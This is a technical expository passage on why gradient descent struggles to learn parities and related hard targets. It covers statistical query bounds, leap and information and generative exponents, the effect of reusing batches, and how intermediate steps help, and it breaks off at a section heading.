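Suppose there are n inputs, each +1 or −1, and all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely. For a hidden subset S, let χ_S(x) be the product of the inputs in S, which is the correct label. Let f(x) be the network's output at its current weights w. If the loss is half the average squared error,

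L_S(w) = E[½(f(x) − χ_S(x))²]

then its gradient is

∇L_S(w) = E[f(x)∇f(x)] − E[χ_S(x)∇f(x)]

Here E is the average over all inputs, and ∇f(x) lists how fast the output on x changes with each weight. The first term is the same for every S, so all the information about the hidden subset is in the second term, which is the correlation between the correct label and the network's gradient. This correlation is called a Fourier coefficient of ∇f, because any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of parities, much as a sound is a sum of sine waves.

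Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Multiplying χ_S by χ_T cancels the inputs that S and T share, since each of them squares to 1. What remains is the parity of the other inputs, which averages to zero. The 2ⁿ parities therefore behave like 2ⁿ perpendicular axes, and Pythagoras's theorem holds for them. In this form it is known as Parseval's identity:

Σ_S ‖E[χ_S(x)∇f(x)]‖² = E‖∇f(x)‖² = G²

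The sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets, and G² is the mean squared length of the network's gradient. Dividing both sides by 2ⁿ gives an average squared signal of G²/2ⁿ.

A neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) illustrates the identity. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight connecting the neuron to it is the neuron's value, which is 2 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on the other three inputs, so the derivative's mean square is 4/4 = 1. The four parities are the constant 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Each has a correlation of ½ with the derivative, so each squared correlation is ¼, and the four add up to the mean square of 1.

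With 30 inputs there are 1,073,741,824 subsets, and the typical signal is G divided by the square root of that number, or G/32,768. With 60 inputs it is about a billionth of G. Few subsets can produce a much larger signal, because the squared signals have a fixed total. At any given weights, at most 10,000 of the billion subsets of 30 inputs can produce a signal larger than G/100.

This calculation does not depend on the network's architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove more generally that, for any family of N targets that are uncorrelated with one another, the variance of the gradient across the family is at most G²/N. Their theorem also covers common classification losses, such as the hinge loss. When labels are ±1, the gradient of such a loss again splits into a part that does not depend on the label and a part that is multiplied by it, and the same argument limits the second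 part.

In practice, training estimates the average over all inputs from b random examples. The sampling error is about G/√b, so the signal stands out only when b is close to 2ⁿ. With 30 input bits, that means about a billion examples per step, as many as there are possible inputs, although 40 examples are enough to identify the subset. A wider network may have a larger G, but its sampling error grows in proportion. Rounding can also hide the signal. Single-precision arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits, and with 48 input bits the typical signal is G/2²⁴, so it can be lost when added to a number of size G.

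The signal is also spread unevenly over the subsets. At random starting weights, a neuron correlates much more with parities of a few inputs than with parities of many, so most subsets get less than the average signal. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that ordinary SGD learns parities of a few inputs.

### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns turned this kind of limit into a general theory in the 1990s. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm submits a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ over the data, with an error of up to τ. It can use the answers to choose its next query, but it never receives individual examples. An SQ algorithm is efficient if its running time, its number of queries and 1/τ are all polynomial in n.

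A correlational SQ algorithm is more restricted. It submits a function φ(x) of the input alone and receives the average of y·φ(x), again with an error of up to τ. When labels are ±1, the restriction costs little, because any query splits into two parts:

φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x)

The average of a(x) depends only on the inputs, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without labels. With real-valued labels the difference is larger, because an SQ algorithm can also query averages of y² or other functions of the label.

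According to Furman and colleagues, Kearns proved that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn the class of all parities. The main step of the proof again uses Parseval's identity. Since b(x) lies between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with it. For all the others, zero is an acceptable answer for the average of y·b(x), so the query cannot distinguish between them. With 100 inputs and τ = 1/1,000, each query can exclude at most a million of about 10³⁰ subsets, so the learner needs something like 10²⁴ queries.

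With 30 inputs and the same τ, the bound is only about a thousand queries. A single gradient step on a network with 10,000 weights amounts to 10,000 queries, one per weight, so the bound alone does not explain why real networks fail on 30 inputs. The bound assumes the best possible choice of queries, but in ordinary training the queries come from whatever functions the network happens to compute.

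Gradient descent fits the SQ model because each entry of the gradient is an average, over the data, of a quantity that depends on one example at a time. The error from rounding that entry to limited precision corresponds to the tolerance τ. Training p weights for T steps is therefore an SQ algorithm with pT queries. With squared loss, it is a correlational SQ algorithm, since the labels enter the gradient only through E[y∇f(x)].

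One weakness of Kearns's theorem is that it allows the errors to be as unhelpful as possible, while rounding and sampling errors in real training are more or less random. Abbe and Sandon proved a version with random noise by comparing two training runs, one with the true parity labels and one with coin flips as labels. At each step, the two runs differ only by the tiny signal, and Gaussian noise larger than the signal makes this difference almost undetectable. The differences add up, but after too few steps the trained networks are still statistically almost identical, so the one trained on the true labels does hardly better than the one trained on coin flips, which cannot predict parity.

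Their theorem applies to full gradient descent on any network of polynomial size, from any starting weights. For large enough n, accuracy on a random parity stays below ½ + 2^(−n/10) if there are fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, the noise variance is at least 2^(−n/10), and the learning rate and gradient entries are at most 2^(n/10). The required noise is tiny when n is large, but the theorem covers few steps when n is small. It would cover fewer than eight steps at n = 30 and about a billion at n = 300.

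### Why Gaussian elimination succeeds

Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it works with individual examples instead of averaging them. With inputs and labels written as 0s and 1s, suppose one example is (1, 1, 0) with label 1 and another is (0, 1, 0) with label 0. Adding them modulo 2 gives (1, 0, 0) with label 1, so the first input belongs to the hidden subset.

Averaging destroys this information. Let χ_T(x) be the parity of the bits of x in subset T, with parities and labels written as ±1. The average of the label times χ_T(x) is 1 if T is the hidden subset and 0 if it is any other subset. Searching with such averages is like guessing a password, because every wrong guess gives the same answer. A query can test many subsets at once by combining their parities, but its limited total correlation is then divided among them.

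The failure comes from how gradient descent uses data. Abbe and Sandon point out that their theorem needs only an exponentially small amount of noise in the gradients, and that the same amount of noise in the labels would not affect Gaussian elimination. They also note that descent methods do not explicitly remember earlier examples. SGD changes the weights a little after each batch and then discards the batch, whereas elimination keeps the examples until it can combine them.

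### Early experiments

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained on fresh random inputs in the parity experiment that stalled at around 30 inputs. In a second experiment in the same 2017 paper, they posed a much smaller parity problem using images. Each data point was a set of k black-and-white images, 28 by 28 pixels, each showing one straight line. A line counted as +1 or −1 depending on whether it sloped up or down, and the set's label was the product of the k values.

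A convolutional network, a standard design for images, gave each image a score, and a second network combined the scores into an answer. The researchers compared end-to-end training, which used only the final label, with decomposed training, which also used the correct slope of each line to give the first network its own objective. End-to-end training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. Decomposed training succeeded for every number of images they tried and needed only 2,500 steps.

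They also analysed an idealised version of the task, with Gaussian inputs of dimension d and a linear rule for labelling each image. The squared signal is then at most

G² · (C·√(k·log d / d))ᵏ

for some constant C. With d = 784, the number of pixels, and ignoring C, the factor that multiplies G² is about 0.09 for one image, 0.02 for two and 0.004 for three. In the real experiment, they measured the ratio of signal to sampling noise at the starting weights, and it became extremely small from three images onwards. An earlier experiment of a similar kind had blamed local minima for the failure, but these measurements suggest that the gradients were simply too uninformative.

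Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers on a fixed set of 1,000 images. Each image was a 13-by-13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half, and the task was to predict whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient on a fixed set of images contains plenty of information about those images, which let the network memorise them.

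All these experiments used small networks and short training runs. They illustrate the mechanism well, but 30 inputs and three images are not thresholds for current systems.

### Smooth inputs and periodic targets

Shamir (2016) showed, in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, that the gradient can carry almost no information about the target even when the inputs are smoother than random bits. This matters because real data rarely consist of random bits. The hard targets in that paper have the form ψ(w*·x), where w* is a hidden direction and ψ is a periodic function, such as a cosine. A small ReLU network can easily express or approximate continuous functions of this kind on any bounded set of inputs.

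A cosine with Gaussian inputs makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the target is cos(2πw*·x) and the model is cos(2πw·x), so that training only has to find w*. The correlation between the two functions is

½·exp(−2π²‖w − w*‖²) + ½·exp(−2π²‖w + w*‖²)

If w is at a distance of 1 from both w* and −w*, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. At larger distances it shrinks even faster. Only a model already close to the answer gets a useful gradient, and in many dimensions a random starting point is almost never close.

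Shamir proved that the same thing happens for any model and for a broad class of smooth input distributions, including mixtures of Gaussians. If w* has length 2r and a random direction in d dimensions, the variance of the gradient across possible targets is exponentially small in the smaller of d and r². The length matters because a long w* makes the target oscillate rapidly, whereas a target that barely completes one cycle over the data can leave plenty of signal in the gradient. Like the parity calculation, this result needs no cryptographic assumption, but it applies only to methods that use gradients.

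The paper also gives evidence that a simple target is not enough to guarantee learning on every input distribution. The targets it studies add up the outputs of a slowly growing number of ReLU neurons and clip the result to between 0 and 1. For almost any fixed choice of the neurons' weights, there is an input distribution on which no efficient algorithm can learn the target if the algorithm is unaffected by stretching or rotating the data. Gradient descent has this property if engineers first rescale the inputs to a standard shape, which is a common step. This second result does depend on an assumption related to the hardness of refuting random K-SAT formulas. A guarantee that gradient training works therefore requires assumptions about the target and the inputs together.

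### Targets fixed in advance

The average over subsets doesn't rule out that one particular parity is easy, such as the full parity, which is the product of all the inputs. Earlier work used a symmetry argument to show that some fixed parities are hard. If reordering the inputs makes no difference to the training method, the method does equally well on every subset of the same size, so success on one subset of size n/2 would mean success on an enormous number of them. The full parity uses the only subset of its size, so this argument doesn't show that it is hard.

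Shoshani and Shamir, whose theorem does cover the full parity, looked at the neurons instead. The gradient for a ReLU neuron depends on a threshold function, which equals 1 when the neuron's weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that if the weights w are random and Gaussian, the correlation c_S(w) between this function and the parity on S satisfies

E[c_S(w)²] < 6·exp(−|S|/4)

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For 100 inputs, the typical correlation is below 0.00001.

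Exceptional weights do exist. If all the weights are equal, for example, the threshold function is a simple majority vote, and its correlation with the full parity can be as large as about 1/√|S|. Shoshani and Shamir therefore had to show that training does not reach such a region. They compare the real run with one in which every very small gradient is replaced by zero. Until the altered run reaches an exceptional region, it is a pure random walk, which is very unlikely to get there in a realistic number of steps.

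This proof covers a full hidden layer only when the loss rewards nothing but correlation with the label, and it covers squared loss only for a single neuron. It does not cover SGD, because the noise from random batches depends on the weights and is not equal in all directions. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard for SGD with a very broad class of architectures. Some restriction on the architecture is unavoidable for a fixed target, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its inputs in sequence, can solve the full parity.

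A recent theorem concerns the Möbius function μ(m), a fixed function from number theory. It is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides m. Otherwise it is +1 if m has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Mathematicians have long believed that its values behave much like random ones.

*On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) proves that noisy gradient descent cannot learn μ(m) from either of two natural descriptions of m. The network receives either the remainders of m after division by d different primes or the d digits of m in a fixed prime base, with each remainder or digit encoded as a point on a circle. The result covers fully connected networks of any depth and width that start from Gaussian weights. If the number of steps, the cap on gradient size and the inverse of the noise are all polynomial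 in d, the network almost never does noticeably better than always outputting zero. The paper proves similar limits for correlational SQ algorithms and for kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a fixed set of features.

The proof uses symmetry. Rotating the points on their circles turns μ into a different target but doesn't affect this kind of training, so training must do equally well on all the rotated versions. These versions are hard to learn together if μ correlates only weakly with each of the basic waves in this encoding, which play the role of the parities. The number-theoretic part of the proof bounds those correlations. For remainders, the bound follows from a theorem that Harold Davenport published in 1937. For digits, Pozdnyakov extends work by Ben Green and Jean Bourgain on binary numbers.

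A small network can compute parity, but the standard way to compute the Möbius function μ(m) is to factor m, which is slow for large numbers. Training on μ(m) may therefore fail partly because no small network can compute it, as well as because the gradient carries too little signal. The guarantee for digits is also weak at practical sizes, since the bound on the probability of success shrinks like exp(−A·d^(1/10)) for some constant A, and d^(1/10) is only about 2 when d = 1,000.

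The theorem doesn't cover a transformer that learns its own encoding of the digits and trains with SGD, but Pozdnyakov still expects such a transformer to fail. In Lowry-Duda's experiments, transformers learned to predict better than chance whether μ(m) is zero, but did poorly at predicting its sign.

### Can small batches get round the limit?

SGD computes gradients on small random batches instead of averaging over all inputs, and the gradient on a single example can contain a lot of information about that example. Abbe and Sandon's specially built network uses this information and can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

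The network consists of a circuit and a memory. The circuit carries out the steps of the chosen learning algorithm. Its neurons always stay where their activation function is flat, so their derivatives are zero and training never changes the circuit. The memory stores each bit as the sign of a particular weight. The circuit controls which of these weights have a nonzero gradient, so an ordinary SGD step flips exactly the bits that the algorithm needs to change.

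When the network's answer is correct, the gradient is zero and the network can't write anything to memory. During the learning phase it therefore guesses at random and stores new information only when the guess is wrong. To learn parity, it collects labelled examples until every possible input is a sum of stored ones, which takes about 2n examples. It then predicts the label of a new input by adding up the labels of the stored examples that sum to it. This is essentially Gaussian elimination, and it uses gradient steps only to write to memory.

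Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) extended the construction to larger batches in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. Suppose each gradient entry lies between −1 and 1, and the computer rounds it to precision ρ. If the batch size b satisfies bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples.

The method recovers a single example from averages. An average of b zeros and ones is a multiple of 1/b, so the exact count can be recovered from the rounded average if the rounding is fine enough. The method counts how many examples in a batch begin with a certain string of bits. If several do, it makes the string longer and repeats the count on a new batch. Once exactly one example matches, the other averages from that batch give the rest of its bits. On average, this takes a number of batches proportional to n.

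Single-precision arithmetic is precise enough for this, since a batch of 256 needs about 12 binary digits and a batch of a million needs about 23. Abbe and colleagues also proved that SGD can do no more than an SQ algorithm when bρ² is well above log n. With 8 binary digits, the batch size must exceed 65,536 times a constant and a logarithmic factor for this to hold. Between these two conditions, the power of SGD is unknown. Much real training therefore falls outside the range where the SQ theorem strictly applies, so the theorem alone cannot show that such training must fail on parity.

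The construction is nevertheless a poor description of ordinary training, because its starting weights already contain a complete learning algorithm. The designers built in Gaussian elimination, so gradient descent does not discover it, and they also built in the mechanism that lets gradients write to memory. Standard random starting weights contain neither.

Size and noise are less convincing reasons to dismiss Abbe and Sandon's construction. Their first design needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, but they calculate that a different activation function would cut the minimum to about 1,000. The network also tolerates a modest amount of noise in its weights.

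Larger random disturbances do make it fail. Abbe and Sandon consider SGD with one example per step, and add random noise to all the starting weights and a little more at every step. They then reduce the learning rate and increase the number of steps in proportion, which would normally barely change the result of training. Accuracy on parity falls towards one half as long as the derivatives of the loss stay moderate. At small learning rates the added noise is generally much smaller than the gradient steps, so it does not simply overwhelm them. This suggests that the memory machinery depends on carefully chosen weights and step sizes.

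Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it starts from weights that earlier training produced, which may already contain useful algorithms. These weights are neither random nor designed by hand, so theorems about random starting weights do not apply. The SQ bound still applies to a parity chosen at random, but only when batches are large enough for the precision in use.

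## How fast does difficulty grow with the structure of the target?

Most subsets of n inputs contain about n/2 of them, so results about random parities mainly concern large subsets. A k-sparse parity uses only k of the n inputs, so there are far fewer candidates when k is small. With n = 50, there are 19,600 subsets of size 3 and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ of size 25. For a fixed k, the number of candidates grows polynomially, like nᵏ. Such targets are learnable in principle, but learning them can still take an impractical number of steps and examples.

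### Sparse parities

A statistical query algorithm whose answers contain a constant amount of noise needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as nᵏ. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al.) tests how close ordinary SGD comes to this limit. Its experiments cover 15 kinds of small network, including networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons and single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped activations. The problems have n = 10, 20 or 30 inputs and a hidden subset of k = 2, 3 or 4 of them, and each batch contains 1 to 1,024 fresh examples.

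In every combination, SGD with the best of four learning rates reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network. The exponent increased on larger problems, so extrapolating the curve far beyond about 30 inputs would be unreliable.

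Suppose a single ReLU neuron starts with equal weights and is trained to correlate with the label. The gradient for weight i is the average of the label times xᵢ, over the examples that switch the neuron on. If input i is in the hidden subset, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that input and leaves a parity of k − 1 inputs. Otherwise it adds an input and gives a parity of k + 1. The neuron is on when most inputs are +1, and this majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the gradient is larger in magnitude for weights on inputs in the hidden subset.

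With n = 51 inputs and k = 4, the gradient has size 0.0011 for each of the four hidden inputs and 0.00007 for each of the other 47. An average over about ten million random examples is precise enough to separate the two groups, although there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations of input values. In general, the number of examples needed grows like nᵏ⁻¹, up to logarithmic factors.

### Progress that the loss does not show

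In most of these runs the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. A natural guess is that SGD wanders at random until it happens to find the subset. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this:

- Random guessing often succeeds early, but in a million runs on one problem, none finished much sooner than usual.
- Runs that started from the same weights finished at similar times even when they received different examples.
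- Widening the network to as many as three million neurons did not speed up learning in proportion, as it would if each neuron were searching independently.

During the flat period, the weights on the hidden inputs drift in one direction while the others move back and forth. After t steps, the drift is proportional to t and the random movement only to √t. The loss falls once the weights on the hidden inputs have grown larger than the rest. While the loss is still flat, the largest change in any weight since the start grows faster than random movement would explain, so it can be used to measure progress.

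A network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of inputs, shows why the final drop is so abrupt. The average gradient for each hidden weight is the product of the other k − 1 hidden weights, so growth in one speeds up growth in the others. Barak and colleagues proved that when k ≥ 3 and gradient descent takes very small steps, the share of training time with error above 49% approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows.

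A flat loss curve may therefore mean either that training is making no progress or that it needs more steps. Examining the weights can help distinguish the two, but this is easier when researchers already know which inputs matter.

### Staircases and leaps

The number of hidden inputs does not determine the difficulty by itself. Consider two targets on n random ±1 inputs:

- the staircase, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
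- the product, x₁x₂x₃

The staircase and the product depend on the same three inputs, which SGD has to identify. In the staircase, x₁ correlates with the label by itself, so SGD finds it quickly. When x₁ = 1, the label is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so neurons that respond to x₁ can pick up x₂. When x₂ is also 1, the label is 2 + x₃, which reveals x₃. In the product, no single input or pair of inputs correlates with the label, so SGD has to find all three inputs at once from a signal of size about 1/n.

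*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this difference with a number called the leap. The target can be written as a sum of products, and each product, taken in order, adds some number of inputs that did not appear in the earlier ones. The leap is the largest of these numbers, with the products ordered to make it as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 and the product has leap 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because its products add one, two and four new inputs.

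They conjecture that SGD on fresh examples learns a target of leap L in about

n^max(L − 1, 1)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step takes about n operations per neuron, so the total time is about n^max(L, 2). With 1,000 inputs and no constant factors, the staircase would take about 1,000 steps and the product about a million. Kernel methods, with their fixed features, need at least on the order of n³, or a billion, examples for either one.

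Extra terms can therefore make a target much easier to learn. The product of six inputs has leap 6, and learning it would take about 10¹⁵ steps if there are 1,000 inputs in total. Adding the product of three of those six inputs to the target lowers the leap to 3 and the number of steps to about a million.

The conjecture applies only when the inputs are independent and either ±1 or Gaussian, and the number of hidden variables stays fixed as n grows. The network must be fully connected, with random starting weights that favour no direction. The conjecture also excludes a negligible set of coefficients for which terms can cancel in unhelpful ways.

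Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result. Their theorem covers Gaussian inputs, a network with one smooth hidden layer, and sums of nested products in which each new product adds at least two variables, counting powers. They train the hidden layer before the output layer and artificially limit the size of its weights. Under these conditions, the hidden layer finds all the relevant variables in about the predicted number of steps.

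They also trained both layers together, without the limit, on a target with 100 inputs:

x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄

The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before each new product. The plateaus lasted roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps, which matches leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. Each plateau corresponds to a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but can still decrease in some direction. Furman and colleagues found an even flatter saddle in their simplified model. When the model has half learned a parity of n inputs, it can reach a saddle where roughly the first n/2 − 1 orders of the loss's expansion show no direction of descent.

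A small leap does not guarantee easy learning when the number of hidden variables grows with n. For example, a target can contain a linear term for each relevant input, plus a parity of many of them. Its leap is 1, because the linear terms reveal all the relevant inputs. But SGD may fail to learn the parity even after it has found those inputs.

### The information exponent

Similar rules apply when the label depends on a hidden direction instead of a hidden subset. Suppose each input x is a list of n independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is

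y = g(z), where z = θ·x

Here θ is a hidden direction of length 1 and g is a fixed function. Theorists call this a single-index model. Hermite polynomials now play the role of the parities. The first four are

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

The Hermite polynomials Heₖ(z) are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian. The information exponent of a function g is the lowest order k ≥ 1 at which Heₖ(z) correlates with g(z). It is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for |z| and 3 for z³ − 3z.

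*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced this exponent and used it to predict how many examples online SGD needs. Online SGD uses each example once. In this setting, the model already has the right function g and only has to learn θ. The overlap m between its current direction and θ starts at about 1/√n, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

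The average gradient towards θ is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. With n = 10,000 inputs, m starts at about 1/√n = 0.01, so for k = 3 this signal is about 0.0001. Over T steps, the signal adds up to Tmᵏ⁻¹, while the random noise from individual examples adds up to about √T in the same units. The signal therefore exceeds the noise after roughly m^(−2(k−1)) = nᵏ⁻¹ steps.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that online SGD needs about n examples for k = 1, n log n for k = 2 and nᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the average loss depends only on the overlap and keeps falling as a positive overlap grows, that the gradient noise is not too large, and that the step size is in a suitable range. When k is 2 or more, SGD uses almost all the examples to reach a noticeable overlap. It then needs only about n more, so the loss has a long plateau followed by a fast drop, as in sparse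 parity.

### The generative exponent

The information exponent describes methods that only measure correlations with the label. A method that first applies a function to the label may find a much stronger signal. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any such function can produce.

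The target y = z³ − 3z has an information exponent of 3 because the averages of yz and y(z² − 1) are both zero. But the average of y³z is 324, so the cubed labels correlate with z and the generative exponent is 1. More generally, every polynomial has a generative exponent of 2 if it is even (takes the same value at z and −z) and 1 otherwise.

The table shows the predicted number of examples for three targets with n = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The correlational figure is n^(k/2), where k is the information exponent, and the statistical query figure is n^(k*/2), where k* is the generative exponent. If either formula gives less than n, the table uses n.

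| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online SGD | Best correlational method | Best statistical query method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

No function of the label makes the target z²e^(−z²) easier to learn. Damian and colleagues proved that smooth targets exist with any generative exponent, and they constructed an efficient algorithm that matches the statistical query bound. Exhaustive search needs only about n examples whatever the exponent, but it takes far too long. As with parity, some special methods are not subject to the bound. For certain periodic targets without noise, lattice algorithms find the direction in polynomial time, which statistical query methods cannot do.

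Changing the labels can even reveal a target when the average label contains no information about it. If y is z multiplied by independent random noise with mean zero, the average label is zero for every z, so the information exponent is infinite. Squaring the labels gives an average proportional to z², so the generative exponent is 2.

### Why reusing a batch helps

The correlational bound may not limit gradient training that uses the same examples more than once, as most training does, because the second use can automatically apply a nonlinear function to the labels. Researchers often treated the bound as a limit on gradient training because a gradient step on squared loss depends on fresh labels only through correlations.

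Suppose one neuron computes φ(w·x), and SGD takes a step on the example (x, y). The step adds a multiple of yx to the weights. If SGD then returns to the same example, the neuron's weighted sum has changed by an amount proportional to y‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is about n, a step size of about 1/n makes this change proportional to y and independent of n. The next gradient is therefore proportional to

y·φ′(w·x + cy)·x

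where c is a constant and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. For a smooth curved activation, expanding φ′ produces terms such as y²x and y³x. When the target is z³ − 3z, the average of y³x points along θ, so the second step moves the weights in the right direction. On a fresh example, the earlier change to the weights would have no special connection with the new label, and this effect would be absent.

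*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proved that two steps on the same batch are enough to find a noticeable overlap for a broad class of targets, with a number of examples proportional to n. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, a single ReLU neuron learned part of the hidden direction of z³ − 3z in two steps on the same batch, but none of it when each step used a fresh batch. The proof refuted a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that, for a target of leap L > 2, reusing examples could reduce the number needed only to about n^(L/2).

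Neither method learned z⁴ − 6z² + 3 in a fixed number of steps. This target is even, so no function of the label correlates with z. With Gaussian inputs, the product x₁x₂x₃ has a similar symmetry. Flipping the signs of both x₁ and x₂ leaves the label unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with x₁. For parity, whose labels are ±1, applying a function to the labels cannot help.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, proved that a network can go beyond a noticeable overlap and learn any single-index polynomial to high accuracy from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. This includes polynomials that are even functions, because training may run for longer than a fixed number of steps. Other targets require about n^max(k* − 1, 1) examples, where k* is the generative exponent.

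The proof by Lee and colleagues assumes a modified form of training, in which the layers are trained separately and the neurons have specially chosen polynomial activations. In an experiment on z³ − 3z, however, they used an ordinary network of 1,024 ReLU neurons. After 16,384 steps on the same batch, it reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to n. Online SGD did not find the direction even with order n² examples.

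Learning parity from fewer examples still takes a lot of computation. Barak and colleagues also trained networks on fixed sets of far fewer than nᵏ parity examples, going through each set many times. With a suitable penalty on large weights, some networks first memorised the examples and only much later learned the parity, a pattern known as grokking.

### Other optimisers and deeper networks

The learning rate affects which exponent applies. If the step size is far below 1/n, the term cy in the formula above almost disappears, and reusing an example barely changes the labels. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) analyses the transition between the two exponents as the learning rate grows. But a larger learning rate is not enough by itself. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) shows that plain SGD on fresh examples still needs roughly nᵏ⁻¹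 steps for information exponent k ≥ 2, even without the very small learning rate that Ben Arous and colleagues' theorem required.

Reusing the data can also help in ways that a change of labels does not explain. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies an even target with generative exponent 2, where one-pass SGD needs about n log n examples. Gradient descent on the whole dataset avoids the logarithmic factor, which is about 7 when n = 1,000. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) instead adds random noise to the steps and averages the weights over time.

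Label noise can make a target harder to learn than its generative exponent suggests. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), high noise can make efficient algorithms need far more examples than are needed to determine the target, even when the generative exponent is only 2.

Leaps also occur in ordinary targets. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that the sum of two ReLU neurons has leap 2, although each neuron alone has leap 1. Training first finds the direction halfway between the two neurons, which gives a strong linear signal. It then has to find the direction that separates them, which gives a weaker signal. For targets with several hidden directions, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that networks can often do much better than the older rates based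 on the leap, provided the target is generic, a condition that excludes special symmetric cases.

Most of this theory concerns networks with one hidden layer. To study deeper ones, researchers use the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar in which a class label expands into s symbols, each of those expands into s more, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has m alternative expansions. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) reports that deep networks need roughly m^L labelled examples. With s = 2, m = 10 and L = 4, that is about 10,000 examples for inputs of 16 symbols. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that gradient descent can learn this grammar one layer at a time, if each layer is accurate enough for the next to build on.

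### How far the predictions have been tested

The experiments behind these scaling laws use random bits, Gaussian inputs or artificial grammars, with targets that the researchers chose. *From Information to Generative Exponent* mentions an extension to inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction, but images and text do not have this symmetry either. Predicting the training time for a real task would require knowing its hidden variables and how the label depends on them, which people usually find out by training.

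Dandi and colleagues argue that real data may be easier to learn from than the one-pass theory suggests. Real datasets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass could have some of the benefits of reusing data. Their simulations do not test this, because they use independent Gaussian inputs. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as writing programs or understanding language contain subproblems that resemble sparse parity.

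## Do intermediate steps make a hard target learnable?

Training often succeeds on a hard target when the examples include intermediate results. Each step can be easy to learn even if the answer alone gives gradient descent almost no signal. However, someone has to supply the steps, which for parity requires already knowing the hidden subset.

### Parity one step at a time

Suppose the label is the product of four hidden inputs out of 100, say x₃, x₈, x₂₀ and x₄₁. A model trained on the label alone has to find all four together. Now suppose each training example also contains a running product:

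s₁ = x₃x₈, s₂ = s₁x₂₀, s₃ = s₂x₄₁

The last value is the answer. If the four inputs are −1, −1, +1 and −1, the example shows +1, +1, −1. The model learns to predict each of these values from the inputs and the values before it, much as a language model learns to continue a text.

Each step multiplies only two values. This is still a parity, and neither value alone correlates with the product, but a pair is much easier to find than a group of four. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four inputs out of 100 and only 4,950 ways to choose two. If G is the typical size of the network's gradient, the bound from Parseval's identity limits the average signal to about G/2,000 for four inputs and G/70 for two. A network near these limits would need about four million examples to detect the signal from the answer alone, and about 5,000 to detect it for each step.

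The gap widens quickly as the hidden subset grows. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 inputs out of 64. A running product over 32 inputs has 31 steps, with fewer than 100,000 candidate pairs in total. The steps replace one large search with 31 small ones, so the numbers of candidates add instead of multiplying.

### What researchers have proved

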